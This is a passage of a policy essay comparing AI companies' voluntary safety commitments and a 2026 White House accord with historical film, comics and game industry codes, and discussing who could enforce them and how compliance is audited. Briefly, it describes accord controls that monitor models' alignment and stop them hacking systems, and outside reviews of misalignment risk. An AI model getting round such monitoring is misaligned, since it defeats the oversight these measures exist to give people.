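In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. More companies joined in September. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (White House, 2023), describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

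The AI companies' bargain is unusual by the standards of the entertainment codes. In the text they signed, they treated regulation as the expected next step and promised certain conduct until it arrived, whereas the broadcasters of 1928 wrote their code to prevent regulation. The administration could point to commitments before it had a law, and the companies got credit for acting responsibly and helped set the terms.

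But the text left regulation to Congress. It stated what the companies "intend", and set no penalty for changing their minds and no deadline for regulation. More than three years later, Congress has passed no such law, and the companies have kept their promises unevenly. The White House asked for promises because it could get nothing stronger, which fits Lyon's account better than Segerson and Miceli's.

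### The withdrawals of June 2026

For most of this period AI companies faced the threat of a new statute, but in June 2026 the government showed that it could act without one.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), argued that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare recounts these events in *The Many Open Questions About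 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and regards the result as licensing in practice.

This was a serious threat in the economists' sense, because the officials needed no vote in Congress and the penalty left a company without its best products for 19 days. OpenAI's response suggests that companies will comply with a request alone once they have seen what may follow a refusal.

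A threat of regulation is less useful for getting good rules when companies don't know what would trigger it. *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson and Wu, 2003) studied a policy that would tax farmers for pollution only if their voluntary efforts missed a goal set beforehand, so they would know what they had to achieve to avoid the tax. AI companies had no comparable goal in the summer of 2026. On 4 August the largest of them met officials at the White House to try to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A company that doesn't know what will trigger a ban has good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, but little reason to write stricter thresholds into its framework.

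### The accord of September 2026

By September the companies were under pressure from a run of security incidents caused by AI agents and from some developers' own calls for a slower pace. On 29 September President Trump hosted the industry's leaders and published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.

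The signed document has a drier title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, quotes much of the text. Trump signed it along with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

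- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team with the power to check that those controls work and to see that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things.
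- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

None of the four layers requires a company to delay or withhold a model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement either. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive their customers.

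Even the audit depends on details the accord leaves open. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too, because without them, careful auditors will lose work to those who cut corners.

The accord added little to what at least some signatories were already doing. OpenAI had an internal safety group and a board committee overseeing its framework, and Anthropic had provisions for outside review. This matters for the model because a weak threat can produce a code if the code is very cheap. In the table, a weak threat produced no code only because the cheapest code cost 10. Suppose the industry could find one that cost 1 and lowered the chance of a law from 10% to 8%. The total expected cost would be 9, against 10 for doing nothing, so the industry would sign.

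The threat of a federal statute was weak. Trump opposed legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus on it as "elusive". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), there were three major proposals by early December, including a revised version of that bill. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, and any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

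Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Federal News Network reported, which could change the odds of federal regulation. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Some states have passed their own laws, which gives companies another reason to care how responsible they look.

### First step or substitute

People who see the accord as a first step can point to its text, which says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and commits the companies to the four layers whether or not that happens. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step", but towards a standard for self-regulation, so support for the accord as a first step does not always imply support for a statute.

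There is also a precedent for an industry's rules becoming law quickly. In August 1933 the broadcasters submitted a code of fair business practice to the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency. Congress had already passed a statute that allowed the president to give such codes legal force, so when President Roosevelt signed the code in November, it became binding on every station, including those outside the association. It lapsed in 1935, when the Supreme Court struck down the whole scheme. No similar statute exists to give the accord legal force.

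One reason to see the accord as a substitute for regulation is that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The experiments on environmental programmes add to the worry, because a modest scheme weakened demand for law most when the whole industry joined, and most of the leading American developers have signed the accord.

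Critics disagree about how much of this can be fixed. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord can succeed only if binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, published a few weeks before the signing, accepts voluntary standards as a temporary measure but warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

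So far the accord looks more like a substitute for a law than a step toward one. The president who signed it opposes the law it is supposed to lead to, and nobody has announced what failure by the companies would change his mind. From a small set of cases, Cusumano and colleagues found that self-regulation may work best alongside "credible threats of government regulation", and the accord came with no such threat. The companies had seen in June what the Commerce Department could do, but they had no assurance that keeping the accord would protect them from a repeat, or that breaking it would cause one.

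Support from the signatories for a bill would be evidence for the more hopeful reading, but its strength would depend on the bill. A law that only required the four layers would add little to the costs of a company that already had them, and would impose those costs on its rivals. Support for a power to block a release would be stronger evidence, because the signatories could lose the sales of their best model.

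## Enforcement through control of distribution

Neither the accord of September 2026 nor the film code of 1930 came with a means of enforcement. For several years studios tried to get around the film code. After 1934 most of them obeyed it, although its moral rules had hardly changed. By then a film without the code's seal of approval could not get into the theatres where it would have earned most of its money.

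Comics and games followed a similar pattern. Companies kept to a code when distribution gatekeepers refused products outside it. These gatekeepers are the parties between producer and public that can refuse a product, such as theatre chains, wholesalers, console makers and shops.

### Film before and after the seal

Before 1930 the film association's studio committee could only advise, according to Flinders University Library, which hosts the association's archive. The 1930 Code gave the committee little more bargaining power. Studios routinely submitted scripts for a few months, then only when it suited them. In October 1930, Maltby reports, Fox was ignoring the committee's suggestions on one film and Warner Bros. was submitting neither scripts nor finished prints. The studios that cooperated most tended to depend more on theatres that showed films late in their run, so where a studio sold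 its films already affected how far it obeyed.

Even after script review became compulsory in 1931, the producers' jury could overrule the committee, and it was lenient. In December 1932 it accepted the argument that the quality of the novel *A Farewell to Arms* excused the film's breaches of the Code. That autumn Paramount had announced a film of a Mae West play that the association had put off limits. The association's board allowed the film provided it followed the Code and the advertising did not mention the play.

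The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934) describes the new procedure of June 1934 in less than a page. A studio first sent its script in confidence to the Production Code Administration (PCA), which advised it on anything that broke the Code or was likely to cause offence. The studio then made the film and submitted it before sending the negative to the laboratory for printing. The PCA told the studio in writing whether the film conformed to the Code and exactly where it did not. The studio had to make the changes or win an appeal to the association's board before it could release the film.

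These rules also covered any producer who distributed a film through a member company. An independent producer who wanted one of the big companies to distribute his film therefore had to submit it, even though he had never joined the association.

The office's written procedure offers only "advice and suggestions" on scripts, which does not support the First Amendment Encyclopedia's claim that no script could go into production without the consent of Joseph Breen, the head of the office. Maltby agrees that the office's one real power was to withhold the seal from a finished film. But a studio had spent most of its money for the film by then, so it had good reason to take the advice early. The office had to comment on scripts within 72 hours. Writers often left in material they expected to lose, to trade for something else.

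The seal was valuable because of who owned the theatres. The big theatre chains, most of which belonged to studios, agreed not to show a film without it, according to Today in Civil Liberties History. In 1945 the five biggest film companies had interests in only about 17% of the country's theatres (3,137 of 18,076). But in the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people, they controlled at least 70% of the first-run theatres, which showed new films before other theatres did. Thirty-eight of those cities had no independent first-run theatre. These figures come from the Supreme Court opinion excerpted in Digital History's *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc*.

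According to Maltby, about 70% of revenue came from the big companies' first-run theatres. Piepenburg explains that other theatres chose films partly by their first-run results. A film that missed its first run was therefore likely to do badly afterwards too.

Nobody ever collected the $25,000 fine that accounts of the Code often mention as another penalty for releasing a film without approval. The Catholic bishops asked for the fine, and the board agreed to it in July 1934. Maltby calls it "window dressing", and trying to collect it would probably have broken antitrust law.

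Studios had begun to cooperate before the seal was introduced in 1934. By March, before the boycott, Maltby describes Fox, RKO, Universal and Columbia as already showing a willingness to comply. On 2 June, eleven days before the board created the new system, Breen rejected another Mae West film, and within four days Paramount had re-edited it enough that he was prepared to pass it. Pressure from the Catholic campaign was evidently enough to get results that month. But the studios went on submitting their films for decades, and the theatres' refusal to show films without a seal is a better explanation for that than the memory of the 1934 boycott in Philadelphia.

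The effects were large. The number of "problem films" that New York's state censors had to cut or ban fell by 70% between 1934 and 1940, according to Cusumano and colleagues. In a foreword added to its Code in 1944, the association said that all the major companies and 99% of the others worked with the office. It also said that "no one is compelled" to follow the Code, though producers who refused had to do without the theatres.

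Between 1935 and 1945 the office rejected only 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions outright, and it later approved 13 of those. Together with the New York figures, this low number suggests that producers changed their films, or never made the doubtful ones, because they knew the consequences of rejection. Without the New York figures, it might suggest that the office was lenient.

A few producers were able to defy the office. Howard Hughes got a seal for his western *The Outlaw* after making cuts, then promoted the film with pictures of Jane Russell that the association had rejected. The association withdrew the seal, and a court refused to make the association restore it. *The Outlaw* still drew large crowds in the theatres that would show it, no doubt partly because of the scandal.

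### When it pays to comply

All this fits a simple rule. A company complies when the cost of complying is less than the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if it is caught:

cost of complying < chance of being caught × loss

A hypothetical film would earn $10 million, $7 million of it in the main theatres. The Code requires cuts that would cost the producer $2 million in reshooting and lost ticket sales. If the main theatres refuse films that break the Code, the producer will make the cuts whenever the chance of being caught is above 2/7, or about 29%.

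Now suppose that the only penalty is the $25,000 fine. The producer saves $2 million by ignoring the Code, so he would ignore it even if he were certain to be caught. The fine would have to be more than 80 times as large to deter him. The $25,000 fine could still persuade him to drop a single rude word, if that cost him less than the fine.

The loss also depends on how many theatres refuse the film. If half of the main theatres would show it anyway, the loss falls to $3.5 million, and the chance of being caught has to exceed 57% to deter the producer. If three-quarters would show it, the loss is $1.75 million, and the producer ignores the Code even if he is certain to be caught.

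The seal raised the chance that a violation would be caught, as well as the resulting loss. Before 1934, someone had to notice that a film broke the Code and then persuade a jury of producers to agree. Afterwards, every approved print displayed a certificate, so a theatre manager only had to check whether it was there. He didn't need to know the Code or judge whether a scene broke it.

But a gatekeeper such as a theatre or wholesaler loses revenue when it refuses a product, so it will refuse only if selling the product would hurt it more, for example through boycotts or trouble with the police.

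### Comics and the wholesalers

The comics code of 1948 also had a seal, but newsstands sold comics with and without it. Several of the largest publishers never joined the association that issued the seal, and others left. By 1954 the few remaining members were deciding for themselves whether their comics deserved it.

The publishers who wrote the 1954 comics code wanted to show that it was different from the 1948 code. In the text, reproduced in the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund's *The Comics Code of 1954*, they gave an independent authority "strong powers of enforcement" and pledged to accept all its administrator's decisions. But a pledge was little improvement on 1948, and the administrator's only real power was to withhold a seal.

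Wholesalers enforced the comics code. They supplied the newsstands where children bought comics and, with two exceptions, handled only comics that the new authority had approved. William Gaines of EC, whose horror comics had featured in the Senate hearings, at first refused to join the association or submit his comics for review. But he had no other way to reach enough readers, and the comics historian Nyberg describes him giving in because of the wholesalers.

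Gaines soon left the association after falling out with it over a science-fiction story about a black astronaut. At least three accounts of the dispute survive. In one, the administrator rejected the story but backed down when Gaines threatened to sue. In another, Gaines could not get approval and printed the comic with the seal anyway. If that is what happened, it shows a weakness in the arrangement, because a wholesaler who checked only for the seal would not have known that the comic was unapproved. Gaines later gave up comic books, but his humour title *Mad* did very well as a magazine, a format the code did not cover.

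The two exceptions were Dell and *Classics Illustrated*. Dell sold more comics than any other publisher, so a wholesaler who refused its titles would have lost a good part of his comics business. Refusing them would also have spared him very little trouble, because Dell had its own standards and published many comics with Disney characters, which few parents complained about.

Dell's size was probably not the only reason wholesalers carried its comics without a seal. They also carried *Classics Illustrated*, which turned famous novels into comics, without one, though it was a much smaller business. Both had a wholesome reputation. If EC had been as big as Dell, wholesalers would have faced a harder choice between their income and their critics, and the history of comics doesn't show which they would have chosen.

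### Consoles, shops and "Hot Coffee"

The Entertainment Software Rating Board's strictest game rating, adults-only, has in practice worked much like a ban. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo decide which games can run on their consoles, and they require a rating from the board and have not allowed adults-only games. Big chains such as Walmart have also refused to stock unrated and adults-only games.

In 2007 the board gave Take-Two's *Manhunt 2*, a very violent game, an adults-only rating. Sony and Nintendo refused to allow that version on their consoles, so Take-Two delayed the game, toned it down, got a Mature rating and released it by the end of October.

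The same board rates computer games, but nobody controls which programs can run on a PC. Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, does not require a rating, and many of the games it sells have none. Small developers go to the board for a rating if they want to sell on a console, but many don't if they sell only on Steam.

A change of rating had already hurt Take-Two. Its *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* came out in 2004 with a Mature rating, for players 17 and over. The developers had disabled a crude interactive sex scene but left it on the disc. In June 2005 a Dutch hobbyist published a small program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked the scene. On 20 July the ratings board changed the game's rating to adults-only, which raised the recommended age from 17 to 18.

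Walmart, Target and other chains took the game off their shelves. Take-Two stopped making that version, accepted about $25 million in returned games, and produced a new edition without the scene to regain the Mature rating.

The board can also fine companies up to $1 million for submitting incomplete or misleading material, according to Cusumano and colleagues. That is far more than the film association's $25,000, but the returns alone came to about $25 million. If deleting the scene properly before release would have cost $100,000, it would have been worth doing to avoid those returns as long as the chance of discovery was above 0.4%. Either the company thought discovery was even less likely than that or, more probably, nobody did the calculation.

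### Who could refuse an AI model

AI developers have so much money at stake in each release that a gatekeeper would have to threaten a very large loss to influence them. Suppose that delaying a model for a month would cost its developer $500 million, and that outsiders would have an even chance of discovering a release that breached the developer's framework. The threatened loss would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the breach. A business customer that spends $20 million a year cannot threaten that much, but more than fifty such customers acting together could.

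AI models also have no equivalent of the certificate that a theatre manager in 1935 could check for at once. Someone deciding whether to buy or host a model today would have to read the developer's framework and system card and judge whether the two match.

**Cloud providers** have the most direct power, because most leading developers train and run their models at least partly in data centres they don't own. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to use this power. One would require providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. Another would have them keep records, monitor customers' activity and cut off those who break the rules.

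Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a running model and found that fifteen rest on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. But this holds only if the company running the model cooperates, which is a serious limitation when the company to be policed is the developer itself.

Cloud providers can shut a customer down. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it had failed to remove violent posts, and Parler was offline for weeks. No provider is known to have done this to a leading AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also rent it computing power, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. A provider that cut off a leading developer would damage its own investment and probably send a huge customer to a competitor. This puts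 leading developers in a position rather like that of Dell Comics, although they don't have its reputation for being harmless.

Distributors can enforce a code even when they are owned by the companies it covers. The film studios owned the theatres that refused unapproved films. But the studios had agreed on one code and one office to administer it, and each theatre chain knew the others would refuse the same films. Cloud providers have no such agreement, and a joint refusal would carry legal risks.

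**Chip suppliers** are fewer, and Nvidia is by far the most important. It could delay or refuse a developer's next order, but chips already delivered would keep working. It refuses buyers when export law requires it to, but has not made sales depend on how well a developer follows its own safety framework. Such a condition would cost Nvidia revenue and encourage customers to design their own chips, as Google already does.

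Business customers can refuse a model easily, since they can often switch to a rival's, and they have done so when they felt at risk themselves. Samsung, for example, banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in 2023 after employees pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. But frontier safety frameworks cover dangers such as biological attacks, whose victims would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer. A bank choosing a model therefore has much stronger reasons to ask about data leaks and errors than about pathogens.

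**Government buyers** are large customers, and the public can expect them to care about harm to third parties. An executive order of July 2025 told US agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and to write those standards into contracts. A similar clause could require a developer to follow its own safety framework. But an agency may want the most capable model available, or one with fewer restrictions than the developer prefers. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it used export controls, not its budget.

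**Insurers** could refuse to cover a developer, or charge it more, if it broke its framework. But in 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, moved to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, which protects the insurers without making anyone safer. An insurer that does offer cover has limited reason to worry about catastrophes, because its policy caps what it pays. If the cap is $500 million, a disaster that does $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $500 million.

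Film offers a precedent for enforcement by investors. Nakkab, in *Lights, Camera, Action! How Hollywood Avoided Eternal Federal Censorship*, follows the historian Gregory Black in reporting that banks would not lend to producers whose films lacked Breen's approval. Even banks that did not care about morals had a reason to refuse, because a film that the main theatres would not show was unlikely to earn enough to repay a loan. The banks' refusal therefore probably depended on the theatres refusing to show unapproved films.

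AI investors have no comparable reason to refuse, because a developer that breaks its framework can still sell its model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Major investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. This suggests that investors will put the business ahead of a governing body that obstructs it, although the dispute was not about a breach of a safety framework. Investors might behave differently if a breach could lead to a ban or a large court judgment.

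### Direct sales and models that nobody buys

Comics publishers needed wholesalers because they could not run enough newsstands themselves. AI developers depend much less on intermediaries because they sell subscriptions through their own websites and apps, and sell programmers access to their models through their own services. Apple and Google could remove an AI app from their app stores, but customers could still use the developer's website.

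Some developers also publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. No cloud provider can then recall the copies, and users can run smaller models on their own machines. Ansari notes that further training can remove the safeguards built into such a model. A cloud provider's own controls can still apply after the safeguards are removed, but only to people who use that provider.

The Production Code Administration only had to control what reached the theatres, because a film could not corrupt people who never saw it. Frontier safety frameworks also cover models that are not for sale. A model that automates AI research could be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it, and thieves could steal its weights before its release. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, for instance, applied to internal work.

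Before a model is released, customers cannot refuse to buy it, so the threat of lost sales has little effect. Cloud providers, chip suppliers and investors could still put pressure on the developer, which needs computing power and money before it has anything to sell. But they would first have to know what was happening inside the company, and many of them stand to profit if the model succeeds.

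## Checking whether companies follow their own rules

A cloud provider or insurer would have to find out that an AI developer had broken its own framework before it could penalise the developer. Usually only people inside the company can see whether staff follow its published rules.

A company may not follow its own rule, and following it may not do any good. Suppose a shop forbids its staff to sell Mature-rated games to fourteen-year-olds. A cashier may ignore the ban. If she enforces it, she prevents harm only if the game would have hurt the child and the child can't borrow it from an older brother. Stelling and colleagues scored AI frameworks on their wording, which is like grading the shop's policy without checking whether cashiers follow it. Some of the best evidence on cashiers' compliance comes from a US government agency that sent teenagers into shops for more than a decade.

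### Marketing plans and undercover shoppers

In June 1999, after the shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, President Clinton asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department to study whether companies promoted violent entertainment to children. The study took 15 months. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2000), which its chairman gave to a Senate committee, describes the method. The FTC accepted each industry's own ratings and warning labels, without judging how violent any product was, and looked at how companies marketed the rated and labeled products.

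Much of the evidence came from internal marketing plans. Companies wrote these plans to sell films and games, not to impress a regulator, so the plans are unusually good evidence of what the companies intended.

The FTC found in *Marketing Violent Entertainment To Children* that film, music and video game companies routinely targeted under-17s with products that carried their own industry's warnings. They advertised during the television programmes most popular with that age group and in magazines with a large share of young readers, and promoted their products in game rooms and pizza parlours. Companies targeted under-17s with 35 of 44 films rated R for violence, 83 of 118 Mature-rated games and all 55 music recordings with explicit-content labels. For 28 of the films and 60 of the games, the marketing plan expressly included under-17s in the audience.

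Some of this marketing probably broke no rule, because a studio that accepted an R rating and then advertised the film to fourteen-year-olds had still labelled it correctly. The FTC's first recommendation was that the industries "establish or expand" codes against such marketing, with penalties for companies that ignored them.

The FTC also tested sellers by sending unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to shops and cinemas between May and July 2000. The children tried to buy Mature-rated games, recordings with explicit-content labels and tickets to R-rated films. They succeeded 85% of the time with both the games and the recordings. The FTC repeated the survey several times and published the last results in 2013.

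| Share of attempts that sellers refused | 2000 | 2006 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature-rated games | 15% | 58% | 87% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | About half | 61% | 76% |
| Music with an explicit-content label | 15% | 24% | 53% |

Game shops started with about the same compliance as music shops and ended with much better compliance. A few big chains sold a large share of games, and a chain can set its tills to prompt for identification. Several states were also trying to fine shops that sold violent games to minors, and sellers knew that the FTC might check them again. The surveys don't show how much each of these factors mattered, but they show that an industry's compliance can rise from very poor to good in about a decade while someone keeps measuring it.

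The surveys don't show that fewer teenagers played the games, because a teenager turned away by a shop could ask a parent or, increasingly, download the game. They also don't measure harm. In 2000 the FTC noted general agreement that violent entertainment alone does not make a child commit a violent act, although many experts thought it could increase aggression.

### Loot boxes

The game industry did much worse on a rule that no government agency was testing in this way. A loot box is an item that players buy inside a game without knowing what it contains, and critics compare it to gambling. In 2020 the Entertainment Software Rating Board and its European counterpart, PEGI, began adding a notice about "random items" to the ratings of games that sold loot boxes.

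In *Beneath the Label* (2023), Leon Xiao, a legal scholar who studies game regulation, first compared the two boards' loot box labels. Of the games that at least one board had labelled, 60.6% lacked the label from the other. Most of these mismatches arose because the American board would not label older games retrospectively. When Xiao allowed for this, the figure fell to 16.1%. The industry could fairly cite this policy to explain the larger figure, but a parent looking at an older game that still sold loot boxes might find no label.

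Xiao then looked at popular games on Google Play that he knew contained loot boxes and found that 71% had no label. Rating boards can't play every mobile game, so the system there relies on developers to answer a questionnaire truthfully.

The British government decided in 2022 not to legislate on loot boxes and asked the industry to protect players instead. The trade body Ukie published eleven principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. Xiao and Lund later checked the highest-grossing iPhone games. Fewer than a quarter of those with loot boxes disclosed them as the principles required, and fewer than one in ten properly disclosed the odds of winning each item. Xiao and Lund also criticised the lack of enforcement.

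When a cashier refuses to sell a game, the shop loses one sale. A loot box label may put off customers for as long as a game is on sale, and some of those customers spend heavily. This difference in cost may explain part of the gap between the two results, along with the difference in monitoring.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed AI companies from the outside; nobody has sent undercover shoppers into one. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. For example, they split the commitment to protect model weights into three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and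 limits on which staff could reach the weights.

Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and had to justify every score with a quotation from a source. They agreed on 363 combinations, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. Some of the other companies hardly develop frontier models, so parts of the commitments did not suit them well.

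The researchers looked only at what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, not at leaks or news reports. A score of zero meant that they had found no adequate evidence there, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights.

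Companies scored very low on protecting model weights. Eleven got zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out of three indicators each. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the individual scores. The top three companies earned six points in total and the remaining two can have earned only one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

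Other scores were too generous. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and other ways of marking AI-made sound and images, largely because those that made no such products passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The White House had never defined what "protecting children" required, so Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against that goal.

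The scores are useful for comparing what companies disclose. As a measure of conduct, they are more like asking shops whether they check identification than sending in a teenager to find out. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company trying to sell a model would do that anyway.

Outsiders can get closer to the FTC's method once a model is on sale, by opening an ordinary account and asking for help with something the developer claims to block. This tests the product's safeguards, but it doesn't show how the company decided which safeguards the model needed or what staff were doing with the model before release.

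### How a compliance review would work

Checking those decisions requires access to the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent reviewer could establish whether a company was following its own framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would control the risks if the company followed it perfectly. A company could therefore pass a compliance review with an inadequate framework.

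The reviewer would start with documents that show how the company intends to govern itself, such as its policies and organisation chart. Internal reports would show how the company had turned those policies into procedures, and interviews with staff would show whether employees followed them. A thorough review would also cover technical systems, such as those that monitor models.

The next step is to turn the framework into a list of things to check. Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is easy to check. A reviewer can look at the dates, confirm that each report covers the right models and see whether the company disclosed its redactions. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is much harder to check, because it has no numerical threshold. The reviewer could ask OpenAI for a more exact internal standard or report that the promise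 is too vague to check. Either would be better than passing the company because almost any conduct fits the wording.

No existing profession is well suited to checking whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and keep secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR understand frontier AI but are weaker on compliance and confidentiality. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the two could work together.

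A review also brings risks. A reviewer who knows a company's defences can leak or exploit them. The paper cites a count of 247 security incidents involving outside firms at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviewers who hope to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Employees may keep quiet if they fear retaliation, or if a delayed release would cost them money. But some employees tell an auditor things they have never told their managers.

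How useful a review is depends heavily on its terms. In the paper's "minimalist" version, an accounting firm looks mainly at policies and charts, the company announces only that a review took place, and no release has to wait for the result. A company that failed such a review could truthfully tell the public it had been reviewed. In the most demanding version, the reviewer examines technical evidence every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays some actions until it complies in the most important areas. Even a yearly review may be too slow. Anthropic has changed its policy five times in 2026, so a reviewer would first have to work out which version applied to each decision.

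By 2025 Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commission compliance reviews. Elsewhere they remained mostly a proposal.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 some developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies to study particular risks, instead of checking a whole framework line by line.

The terms of review at Anthropic changed quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. They saw only the internal version of the company's August risk report, and Anthropic could redact their review or block its publication. It did neither, but readers have to take such an arrangement partly on trust, because they may never learn of a review that a company blocks.

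In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's. It gave up its veto over their reports but kept a right to redact. METR had been working inside the company since 12 August on a separate question, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and say whether its own findings depended on the missing material.

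*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the evaluation, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

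OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works in an agreed area and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. At both companies, the outsiders control their conclusions, but the developer has a large say over how much of the supporting evidence others see.

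### Anthropic's research threshold

The assessment of Anthropic's research is the best test so far of whether this access reveals anything that a company's own reports do not. It concerned the threshold that Anthropic considers met when AI progress is twice as fast as before and automation is a plausible main cause.

The evaluator METR (2026) had already found in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

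Asking researchers how much faster they work does little to show whether a company has reached the threshold. In the earlier example, where a normal year brings a ninefold gain from tripling both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal improvement in one. Researchers would need to work more than three times as fast to achieve that, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally. If the computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour (since √9 = 3). So a researcher could honestly report working five times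 as fast at a company that was still below the threshold.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a private version. Its best estimate there was slightly under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

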